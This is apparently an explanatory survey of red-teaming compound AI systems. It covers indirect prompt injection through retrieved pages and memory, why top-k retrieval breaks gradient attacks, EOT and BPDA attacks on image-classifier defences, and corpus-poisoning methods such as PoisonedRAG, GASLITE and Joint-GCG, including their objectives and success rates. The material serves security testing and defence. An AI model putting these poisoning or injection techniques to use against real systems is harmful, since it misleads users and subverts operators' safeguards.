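# Red-Teaming Compound AI Systems Whose Context Depends on the Attacker's Input

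## How an attacker's input changes what the model reads

A compound AI system combines a language model with other components, such as a search index, tools, filters or a memory. The term first appeared in a blog post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab, which argued that better performance was increasingly coming from such combinations rather than from the model alone. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes any such system as a function f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components, and D the design that connects them.

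Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. With a model on its own, the tester writes a prompt and looks at the answer. In a compound system, the prompt may also change which documents, tool results or memories the model receives alongside it. That makes attacks harder to design and failed attacks harder to interpret.

### One query, followed through the system

Suppose a customer types into an online shop's assistant: "quiet headphones for long flights, under 200 euros".

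The query goes first to the retriever. The shop has already cut its product pages into chunks, and an embedding model has turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The retriever turns the query into a vector too, ranks the chunks by cosine similarity (a score that reaches 1 when two vectors point the same way) and keeps the best k. A reranker, usually a slower model that needs more compute, then compares these candidates with the query more closely and reorders them. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a product-search pipeline of this kind that passed ten candidates to the reranker and the best five of those to the generator, the model that writes the answer.

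The generator receives the shop's instructions, the query and the five product descriptions as one continuous text. A model's context is all the text it is given when it produces an answer or an action. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is answering with the help of documents from a collection. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave it that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their collection was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words, and they joined the query and a retrieved passage end to end.

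Before answering, the generator may write a request to a stock-checking tool. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. After the answer, the system may write a note to its memory, for example that this customer flies often and has a modest budget. When the same customer asks about suitcases a month later, the memory component fetches the note and the model reads it. Many pipelines have more stages. The example in *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a step that refines the query and ends with compliance and fact checks on the draft answer.

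What a model reads matters for security because current language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data. Everything in the input is just text, and any part of it can in principle influence any part of the output (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*). A sentence in a product description can therefore act as a command. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but that makes it do what an attacker wants. The payload is the part of the attacker's text meant to have this effect.

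The whole arrangement fits in one line:

y = G(x, c(x))

Here x is the input, G is the generator, y is the answer or action, and c(x) is the context that the other components assemble in response to x. The context usually contains x as well, but the formula lists x separately because the model reads x and x also determines what else the model reads. An attacker who changes x to improve its direct effect on the model may unintentionally disrupt its effect on the rest of the context.

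### Three kinds of attacker

How c(x) matters depends on who is writing x.

A malicious user writes the query itself. Anwar and colleagues call the attack jailbreaking when the user tries to bypass restrictions imposed by the model's creator, and direct prompt injection when the restrictions come from the application's developer. In a compound system, the retriever also uses the user's payload as a search query. Adding three sentences of manipulation to the headphone question moves the query's vector, so the retriever may return quite different products. But the user has one large advantage in being able to see the answer and try again.

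The attacker may be a third party who never talks to the assistant but controls a source that the system reads, such as a seller who edits a product page. This attack is usually called indirect prompt injection. If q is the customer's query and x the seller's page, the formula becomes y = G(q, c(q, x)), and the seller's text can reach the model only through c. Yin and colleagues break the seller's task into conditions that must all hold: the retriever has to return the edited page among its candidates, the reranker has to place it high enough to enter the generator's context, and the generator has to produce the result that the seller wants. The same edit affects all three, so a payload that works on the generator may be so unlike a product description that the page no longer matches the query.

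The remaining attacker works through memory, and could be anyone whose text the system stores and reads in a later session, such as a user, a seller whose page the assistant summarised, or the operator of a website that a tool visited. For the attack to succeed, the system must save the attacker's text, perhaps only in paraphrase, and a later query must retrieve it. The attacker may not know what that query will be, what else the memory will contain by then, or whether the attack worked.

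### Why selecting the top k breaks gradients

Following gradients is often the most efficient way to find an input that defeats a neural network. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.30 for "dog". The gradient of that score lists how fast it would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that moves the score the way they want, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The method depends on small changes to the input producing small changes in the output, because the attacker uses those changes to decide how to adjust the input.

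Top-k selection works differently. In this example, the retriever passes the two highest-scoring of three documents, A, B and C, to the model. The attacker owns document C. The scores below are invented.

| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | The model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.71 | A and B |
| The attacker edits C slightly | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 | A and B |
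| The attacker edits C further | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.75 | A and C |
| C is unedited, but a user adds a payload to the query | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 | B and C |

Raising C's score from 0.71 to 0.73 brings it closer to selection, but the model still reads the same text and gives the same answer. The gradient of the answer with respect to C is therefore zero, so the attacker can't use it to tell that the edit helped. Just above 0.74, C replaces B in the context, and the payload in C can affect the answer for the first time.

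When the malicious user adds a payload to the query, every score can change at once, because each measures similarity to the query. In the last row of the table, this makes A drop out even though nobody changed it. A payload tuned while the model was reading A and B now has to work alongside B and C. Between jumps c(x) is constant, so the gradient of the whole system is the same as the gradient with the retrieved documents held fixed. This gradient helps the user adapt the payload to the current documents, but it gives no information about which documents will be retrieved after the next edit.

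Xie, Dai and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with two scores in *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport*. The function that indicates whether the first score is larger jumps from 0 to 1 where the scores are equal. It has no derivative at that point and a derivative of zero everywhere else. They replace it with a smoothed version of top-k, in which an item can be partly selected. Their bound on the approximation error grows as the gap between the scores of the last selected item and the first rejected one shrinks. This is a problem for an attacker, because the gap is small when a document is close to being selected.

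People who train these systems face the same obstacle. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, observe that the usual training gradient adjusts the weights of items already selected but does not directly train the system's choice of items. Lewis and colleagues trained a retriever and a generator together by running the generator with each retrieved passage and weighting the results by the passage's retrieval probability, which let the gradient flow through those weights. Passages outside the top k still contributed nothing. A system that pastes its documents into a single prompt has no such weights, so *End-to-End Trainable Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Relation Extraction* (2024) identifies two breaks in the gradient's path, one where items are selected and another where they are converted into prompt text.

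There are ways around this. Gong and colleagues sample different selections and make those that lead to better predictions more probable. This gives a signal about unselected items, but the estimates are noisy. Two other methods come from research on image classifiers. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises an attack for its average success over random changes to the input. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real component forwards but computes gradients through a smooth approximation of it. An attacker can also try edits without using gradients and observe which ones get a document selected.

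Text is also harder to optimize than images, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. Attackers can use gradients to suggest which words to swap, but in a 2024 review, Anwar and colleagues found such methods much slower and less reliable than similar methods for images, and not significantly better than attacks that used no information about the model's internals.

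### What a test holds fixed

A test result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) separates what attackers can control from what they know. An attacker with white-box access sees the system's internals, including the model's weights, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs. Yin and colleagues compare attacks that need different levels of access. Fixed text that tells the model to drop its task requires no access to the model. Payloads that a second language model refines using the target's outputs require black-box access, and gradient-based optimisation of individual tokens requires white-box access.

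A single label of this kind is too coarse for a compound system. An attacker might have a complete copy of the retriever, because the shop uses a public embedding model, but see only the generator's answers. That attacker can optimise precisely for retrieval but has to guess how the generator will respond.

Testers also choose how much of the system to run. In a frozen-context test, they place the attacker's text in the context by hand and hold the rest of the context fixed. In an end-to-end test, the attacker's text must pass through every component of the running system. For the frozen-context test, Yin and colleagues took the documents the pipeline had passed to the generator before any attack and replaced one with its edited version. For the end-to-end test, they put the edited document back into the collection, rebuilt the index and reran the whole pipeline. The attack with fixed text,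 which had been the strongest in the frozen-context test, then mostly failed before it reached the generator.

A hypothetical example shows how such a collapse can happen. Suppose the retriever returns an edited page for 80% of queries, the reranker passes on half of those, and the payload then works 90% of the time. The end-to-end success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, while a frozen-context test would give a rate near 90%. The two tests may not share exactly the same 90% figure, because the page's position and the passages around it may differ in the live system from those the tester froze. A frozen-context test is still useful because it shows whether the model would act on the payload if it arrived, which matters to a defender who expects attackers to get better at having their pages retrieved.

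Both kinds of test usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated protocol. Anwar and colleagues found that rates from different jailbreak studies were hard to compare because some studies counted a success when the answer began with a set phrase, while others used a trained classifier or human judgement. The chance of at least one success also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker with a hundred attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

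Suppose a tester runs a gradient-based attack on the shop's assistant and records no successes in 500 attempts. This result alone doesn't show whether the system is secure or the test was too weak. The generator may have received the payload every time and not followed it. Or the edited page may have stayed in eleventh place, too low to enter the context, where the gradient was zero and gave the optimiser no information about how to improve the page. In that case, a seller could quickly have got the page into the context by adding a few words about long flights. The failure at retrieval is still useful evidence, since a retriever that reliably drops manipulated pages does protect the customer. But the tester has to show that it keeps dropping them when the attacker is trying to get past it.

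An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs and tunes against a particular system or defence. In their list of open research questions, Anwar and colleagues ask whether developers can build secure systems around models that are not robust, for instance by filtering outputs and preprocessing inputs, and whether researchers can design efficient and effective adaptive attacks against these hardened systems. They had in mind that, in late 2023, gradient-based attacks had trouble with defences as simple as automatically paraphrasing the input or rejecting text that a language model rates as improbable. Some observers found this encouraging. Others, including the programmer Simon Willison, doubted that added complexity could stop a sufficiently resourceful attacker. On that view, the attacks had failed only for practical reasons.

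## Image classifiers that transform their inputs

Researchers had already had a version of this argument about image classifiers. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. One popular remedy was to compress, resize or redraw each image with a preprocessor before classifying it, in the hope of destroying the attacker's changes. This is about the simplest compound system possible. If g is the preprocessor and f the classifier, the output is f(g(x)), and the attacker chooses x but not the image that f receives.

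Standard attacks often failed against classifiers that transform their inputs, and the designers took this as a sign of security. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) gave early evidence that this could be misleading. It studied models that label every pixel of a scene and found that transforming the input made them much harder to fool when the attack ignored the transformation, but only marginally harder when the attack accounted for it.

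### Nine defences from 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. One of the nine was really a way of detecting attacks. The defences' designers argued that they held up under white-box attack, but did not prove it mathematically. In the tests, the attacker knew everything about the system except the random choices it would make when classifying an image.

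Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design denied the attacker a useful gradient even though images that fool the classifier still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what the designers had reported.

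The table shows the share of images that four of the defences still classified correctly, first under the strongest attack their designers had tried and then under the new attack.

| Defence | What it does to the image | Designers' test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales it to a random size and adds a random border | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it, or rebuilds it from patches of clean images, among other methods | over 60% | 0% |
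| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Redraws it to look more like the training images | 46% | 9% |

Defense-GAN, which partly survived, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that some images the generator can produce already fool the classifier, so a perfect version of the defence would have failed entirely. The real version finds the nearest image only approximately, which prevented an attack with those images from working. A second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

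One reason gradients may not help an attacker is that they are shattered, meaning missing or wrong, usually because some operation is not differentiable. For example, thermometer encoding with ten levels turns brightness values of 0.66 and 0.67 into the same code, six ones followed by four zeros, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero when a small edit leaves the top k documents unchanged.

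Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, so the gradient for one random size and border may not help with the next. The designers of the resizing defence had tested it with an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to that set.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through many rounds of computation, because the gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000. Neither result is much use for choosing the next step. The attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through the preprocessor by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

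### Averaging over random changes

The remedy for stochastic gradients came from research on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make things that a classifier would mislabel from any angle. Earlier attacks produced images that often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Expectation over transformation (EOT) puts these changes into the objective:

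maximise over x′:  E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))],  with t drawn from T

Here x is the original image or surface pattern, x′ is the attacker's version, and T is a probability distribution over transformations such as rotations, changes of lighting and camera noise. The first average rewards the attacker when the classifier gives the target label after a random transformation. The second penalises visible differences, measured after the transformation because viewers see the transformed image. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

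To follow the gradient of an average, the attacker uses the identity

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The derivative can move inside the average because changing x does not change the probability of drawing any particular t. The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient by drawing several transformations, applying each to the current image, computing a gradient through the transformation and the classifier, and averaging the gradients. The attacker then moves the image slightly in the averaged direction and repeats the process with new draws. The usual version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which brings the image back within the permitted amount of change whenever a step exceeds it.

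For three-dimensional objects, each transformation was a rendering of the object in a random pose. At each step, Athalye and colleagues averaged over a batch of 40 poses, reusing up to 32 from the previous step to save computation. They could not model real cameras and printers exactly, so they optimised over an approximate distribution that included errors in the printed colours. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

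The approximate distribution was evidently close enough to the real one, but making the attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the object. Against the random-resizing defence, EOT produced the attacker's chosen label for every image tested, even when the attack had to work in all ten runs.

### Replacing the gradient with a stand-in

Averaging does not help when every gradient in the average is zero or missing. For this case, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in their 2018 study. One step works as follows:

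1. Run the real preprocessor on the current image x̂, and the classifier on the result, g(x̂).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the image it received, g(x̂).
3. Carry this gradient back to x̂ through the derivative of a smooth stand-in for g.
4. Change x̂ slightly in that direction and repeat.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. Step 3 then has no effect, so the attacker applies the gradient computed at g(x̂) directly to x̂.

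Treating the preprocessor's slope as 1 works when g(x) is close to x. Suppose a preprocessor rounds brightness to the nearest tenth. It turns both 0.43 and 0.44 into 0.4, so the true derivative there is zero. But it turns 0.53 into 0.5, so over distances larger than one rounding step, the output rises by about as much as the input, and a slope of 1 is a better approximation than a slope of 0. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

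The attack has to keep the real preprocessor in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely, and the one on thermometer encoding became many times weaker.

Defenders soon tried to violate the condition that g(x) is close to x. In *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020) combined compression with operations such as randomly dropping and displacing pixels. The output differs considerably from the input but usually keeps its label. They reported attack success below 7% even after 10,000 rounds of BPDA combined with EOT. This is good evidence that the identity function approximates their preprocessor poorly, but much weaker evidence that other attacks would fail, since they designed the defence around the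 assumptions of BPDA and EOT.

A more elaborate approximation of a transformation can also work worse than a crude one. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) re-examined BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each image. BaRT's designers had tested it with BPDA, training small neural networks to imitate the transformations. In the new tests, accuracy was 52% under the attack with these networks, 36% when the identity replaced them, and 25% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed. One likely reason is that each output pixel of the networks depended only on inputs within about ten pixels, whereas cropping can move part of a 224-pixel-wide image much further.

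### Testing randomised defences in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, ten random draws per step were enough for EOT to reduce the accuracy of one randomised network to zero. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reported no significant gain from using more than ten.

Later work showed that the number depends on how much the gradients from different draws disagree, so there is no general answer. Against a carefully tuned series of random transformations, standard EOT lowered accuracy on a set of ImageNet photographs from 89% to only 71%. Sitawarin and colleagues lowered it to 6% by using a different loss function, an optimiser suited to noisy gradients and a change in how gradients flow through the network. The new loss function and the change in gradient flow made the gradients from different draws agree more closely. Their attack still needed more than a thousand steps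 before accuracy began to level off.

Much of the recent work concerns diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise over many small steps, ideally along with the attacker's changes. By 2025, PGD with EOT had become the usual test, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) called it the "golden standard". That paper used 20 draws per step, as did *NADD* (2026), which ran 200 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

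Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, describe how estimates of accuracy under attack fell for DiffPure, the best-known such defence, as attacks improved. Its designers reported 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Later researchers reported 46.84% using PGD with EOT, and others reported 16.8% when they also controlled the randomness.

Liu and Wei argue that EOT does not fully solve the problem of randomness, because it tunes an image against the average of many random draws, while the system classifies that image using a single new draw. In their tests of a diffusion defence, accuracy was 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% with EOT added. It fell to 23.7% when the attacker could optimise against the same random draw the system would use.

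The 23.7% figure shows that most of the measured protection came from unpredictability. It doesn't predict what a real attacker would achieve in one attempt, because a real attacker usually can't know the draw in advance. But an attacker who can resubmit an image until a favourable draw comes up would overcome some of that protection.

Liu and Wei also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, on average more than tripling the distance in one setting. This undermines the usual reason for using the identity as a stand-in. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) show the consequences in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. BPDA with EOT left a diffusion defence with 86% accuracy, while exact gradients with the same number of draws left 42%. For a related defence with 1,500 purification steps, the figures were 50%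 and 6%.

Exact gradients had seemed impractical because computing them required keeping every intermediate image in memory. Du and colleagues instead recompute each purification step when they need its gradient. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps graphics memory use constant.

They also treat creating an attacked image and evaluating it as separate steps. When they classified 60 attacked images once each, accuracy in three trials ranged from 48% to 58%. Averaging 50 purifications per image narrowed the range to 55–58%. When they rechecked an earlier attack this way, they measured the defence's accuracy at 62%, up from the 47% originally reported. Du and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful as soon as one random run produces a wrong result can overstate the attack's strength.

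Attackers also make ordinary mistakes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a defence that combines several noisy versions of each image, and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. They had to correct an earlier version of their report because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the permitted limit.

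Testing practice still varies, largely because strong attacks take so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that ran for two days on two A100 graphics processors, against a weak, nine-step diffusion defence. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) limited its adaptive test to 20 steps with eight draws each, and left out one competing defence because attacking it would have taken too much computation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that PGD with EOT is more effective against diffusion defences, but uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training. High accuracy in a new paper may therefore still be partly due to the limits of the attack used to test it.

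### When the attacker does not know the preprocessor

All of these attackers knew how the defence worked. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) studied an attacker who could only submit images and see the resulting labels. The average change needed to get an image mislabelled was 3.7 against a classifier alone, and as much as 28.5 when the system first resized or compressed the image. These steps were ordinary image handling and had not been added as a defence.

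Shrinking an image from 1,024 pixels across to 224 by the simplest method keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who doesn't know this wastes queries, mostly changing pixels that the classifier never receives. More queries did not solve the problem. For one attack, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, still well short of what an attacker who knew the preprocessor could achieve.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attacker can identify the preprocessor first. The attacker starts with two images that receive different labels but differ in only one pixel, by the smallest possible amount. Both are so close to the boundary between labels that almost any further change is likely to alter at least one label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessor and modifies both images in ways that preprocessor would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as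 before, so both labels stay the same. If repeated tests change neither label, the attacker accepts the guess.

On models hosted publicly by Hugging Face, this took about 50 queries for common resizing methods and an average of 632 when the image size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. For resizing and cropping, the attacker could then work on images at the classifier's input size and calculate the matching full-size image at the end. With the simplest resizing method, this made the attack as effective as it was against the classifier alone. The improvement was smaller for preprocessors based on neural networks. With one neural compression method, the average change to the image fell from 25.1 to 15.8.

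Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that identifying the preprocessor correctly matters more than using a stronger attack algorithm. An attacker can instead prepare for several possible preprocessors at once. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) proposes averaging the attack's loss over different ways of cropping and resizing a face, much as EOT averages over poses.

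Both approaches depend on a manageable list of candidates. A retriever is harder to identify because its output depends on both its design and the whole document collection, which may change from day to day.

### When the input changes the context

Even if the attacker knew the retriever perfectly, EOT would still have a problem, because its gradient identity requires that the distribution of transformations not depend on x. The turtle meets this requirement, since repainting its shell doesn't change where the photographer stands. But when a seller rewrites a product page or a user rewords a query, the probability of each possible context changes.

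Let p(c|x) be the probability that the model receives context c when the attacker submits x, and let f(x, c) be the attack's success in that context. The average success is the sum of p(c|x) f(x, c) over all contexts. Both factors depend on x, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇E[f(x, c)] = E[∇f(x, c)] + E[f(x, c) ∇log p(c|x)]

The first term, which is the only one ordinary EOT computes, measures how an edit changes the model's response to the contexts it already receives. The second measures how the edit changes the chance of receiving each context, and gives more weight to contexts in which the attack works well.

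Leaving out the second term is sometimes harmless. One of the 2018 defences randomly switches off neurons with probabilities that depend on their activity, and therefore on the image. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over random draws without accounting for this dependence, and still reduced accuracy to zero. The omission matters when the two terms point in opposite directions, as they often will in retrieval, because a stronger payload tends to match the query less well.

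Suppose a seller's page contains a payload. The retriever returns the page for 90% of customers' queries, and the payload works half the time when the model reads it (both numbers are invented). The seller then rewrites the page to make the payload more forceful.

| | Page retrieved | Success once retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| After the edit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
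| After the edit, with retrieval held fixed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The edit makes the attack slightly worse, but a test that holds retrieval fixed shows a large improvement. If the seller makes the edit gradually, with both probabilities changing at a steady rate, overall success rises to about 0.46 when the edit is roughly 30% complete, then declines. A seller who followed both terms of the gradient would stop there, but one who followed only the first term would finish the edit, where success is only 0.40, because the payload keeps getting stronger. This second seller could see overall success falling by rerunning the retriever after every change, but the gradient would still point the wrong way.

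The second term is also hard to estimate. Sampling many variations gives noisy results, as it did for Gong and colleagues. If the retriever always returns the same documents for the same input, the term is zero as long as the selection doesn't change. The term is useful only when something varies, such as the customers' queries, the rest of the collection, or random edits by the attacker.

BPDA has a different problem because its identity stand-in assumes that the preprocessor returns something close to its input. A retriever that receives "quiet headphones for long flights" returns several product descriptions, not a slightly altered copy of the query. The descriptions contain no word that corresponds to "quiet" and would change with it, so the identity's derivative of 1 has no sensible meaning here.

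An attacker could instead use a smoothed version of top-k selection as the stand-in. It would have to predict fairly accurately which documents a change of wording brings into the top k, and the BaRT results show how badly an attack can do when its stand-in mispredicts where pixels move. The similarity score between a page and a query needs no stand-in, because it varies smoothly with the vectors that represent the page's words. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can therefore compute the score's gradient exactly, even while the page ranks too low to be retrieved.

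## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

Most attacks on document collections optimise this similarity score, because the selection step itself offers no useful gradient. In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the collection that a retriever searches, for example by editing a wiki or publishing a web page, and leaves the models alone. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, wrote the attacker's goal as

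maximise over Γ:  (1/M) Σ 1[G(qᵢ, top-k(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = rᵢ]

D is the existing collection and Γ is the set of planted documents. The attacker chooses a wrong answer rᵢ for each of M target questions qᵢ. The bracket equals 1 if the generator gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Both the bracket and the top-k selection change in jumps, so Zou and colleagues replaced the formula with two conditions. The retriever must return the planted document for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the generator must give the wrong answer when given that document (the generation condition).

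The payload can be a false statement instead of a command. Such an attack may work even on a model that ignores instructions in documents, because the system is designed to take facts from those documents.

### Splitting the document in two

Zou and colleagues used a separate piece of text to meet each of the two conditions and joined the pieces end to end. They started with the payload, asking GPT-4 for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a model to the wrong answer. They then checked that a model reading only this passage gave that answer, and asked GPT-4 again if it didn't. If the question is who runs OpenAI and the attacker wants the answer to be Tim Cook, the passage might be a short news item about Cook leaving Apple for the job.

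The other piece has to bring the document into the top k. In the black-box version, it is a copy of the target question, because no other text is more similar to the question. The white-box version starts with that copy and uses the retriever's gradients to choose word swaps that make the whole document more similar to the question. In both versions, the attacker cannot read the collection or query the generator.

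Zou and colleagues planted five documents per question among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. To succeed, a planted document must be retrieved and then lead the generator to the attacker's chosen answer. The black-box version of the attack, which combines a copy of the question with a false passage, produced that answer for 97% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Documents containing only the question were retrieved every time, but produced the chosen answer only 3% of the time. Text optimised only for the generator was never retrieved, and the success rate was 2%. The false passage without the copied question still had a 69% success rate, because a passage on the right subject often matches the question anyway.

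White-box access hardly helped. The white-box attack matched the black-box version's 97% success rate on Natural Questions and did worse on HotpotQA (94% against 99%), where questions require facts from several documents. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damaged the text's meaning, and that the copied question helps with generation as well as retrieval. If so, the two pieces are less independent than the method assumes.

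The 97% also depends on the number of planted documents. The attacker planted five documents and the retriever returned five, so the generator usually read only planted ones. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five documents, genuine passages entered the context and the attack succeeded less often. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved documents, and proposes CorruptRAG as a more practical attack.

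### Gradients as hints

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector e. An attacker who wants to replace one token can estimate the effect on the similarity score from the gradient at that position:

estimated change = (e_new − e_old) · ∇score

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, but swapping a token is a large jump, so the estimate is often wrong. The attacker therefore uses it only to shortlist tokens, then runs the real embedding model on each resulting text and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the estimated gain is 0.03 for one token and 0.01 for another, but the real scores change by −0.01 and +0.02. The attacker picks the second token. BPDA also combines an approximate gradient with a real forward pass.

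Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, built an attack called GASLITE on this kind of token-level search. Their attacker has white-box access to the embedding model but can't read the collection. Each planted document consists of a fixed message followed by a trigger of 100 tokens, and the attacker optimises only the trigger. Given n sample queries, the objective is

maximise over p:  [(1/n) Σ E(qⱼ)] · E(p)

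where E turns a text into its vector and p is the planted document. The bracket is the centroid, or average, of the query vectors. A document's average dot product with all the queries equals its dot product with the centroid, so the attacker has a single vector to aim at however many queries there are. Neither the collection nor the top-k step appears in the formula. An attacker with several documents divides the queries into clusters and aims one document at the centre of each.

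The retriever may split the attacker's planted text into different tokens from the ones the attacker optimised, which can greatly weaken the attack. GASLITE discards candidates for which this happens. An earlier attack that didn't check for it sometimes did worse than just repeating the query.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real Bing queries. The results depended on what the attacker knew about the queries:

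- For a single known query, one planted document ranked first every time, on all nine retrievers.
- For queries about one concept, such as Harry Potter, the attacker saw half of the queries and planted ten documents. On six retrievers, at least one of these appeared in the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries.
- For queries on all kinds of subjects, 100 planted documents reached the top ten for 5–20% of unseen queries on most retrievers.

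Low rates like those in the last test could result from a poor token search. To check, Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the retriever the ideal vectors directly, without finding text to match them. In the single-concept setting, GASLITE was already most of the way to the success rate of this hypothetical perfect attack. A better token search would therefore gain little there, although a different objective might still do better.

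They also found that Contriever, an embedding model common in such experiments and the default in PoisonedRAG, is unusually easy to attack. A single document reached the top ten for every query about a concept. Contriever ranks documents by dot product, which depends on a vector's length as well as its direction, and a token search can find texts with very long vectors. Tests on Contriever alone may therefore make retrieval look easier to attack than it is with other embedding models.

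Filters that reject improbable text caught GASLITE's documents, which read like lists of unrelated words. When Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted the search to produce more probable text, the attack kept most of its effectiveness.

GASLITE optimises only for retrieval. In a test on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, Ben-Tov and Sharif hid ten of their existing documents in the text of the Harry Potter books and asked 20 questions about Harry. At least one planted passage was among the three retrieved for 65% of the questions, but only 35% of the answers adopted the passages' negative view of Harry. Without the triggers, the same message reached the context for 5% of questions and changed no answers.

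### Optimising for both models at once

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, tried to close this gap by optimising one document for the retriever and the generator together. Their attacker has white-box access to both models and can see which documents the retriever returns for the target query. They extended greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a token search that other researchers had developed for jailbreaks, by mixing two gradients at each step:

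g = (1 − α) g_generator + α g_retriever

The retriever and the generator have different vocabularies and split text into tokens at different places, so their gradients don't line up. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on the tokens that both vocabularies share and used it to express the retriever's gradient in the generator's vocabulary. They then spread that gradient over individual characters and averaged it over each of the generator's tokens. The weight α depends on the gap in similarity between the planted document and the best genuine one.

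The attacks used one planted document per query, with Contriever as the retriever and Llama 3 8B as the generator. The joint attack succeeded on 92% of queries from Natural Questions, compared with 72% for a search guided by the generator alone and 50% for the unoptimised document. The planted document ranked outside the retriever's top five for 28% of queries after the generator-only search and 1% after the joint search.

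Most of the improvement remained without the mixed gradient. Wang and colleagues reached 91% success when they used the generator's gradient alone to make the shortlist and the real retrieval score to choose from it. This is encouraging for testers, who can often measure a retriever's score even when they can't differentiate through the rest of the pipeline.

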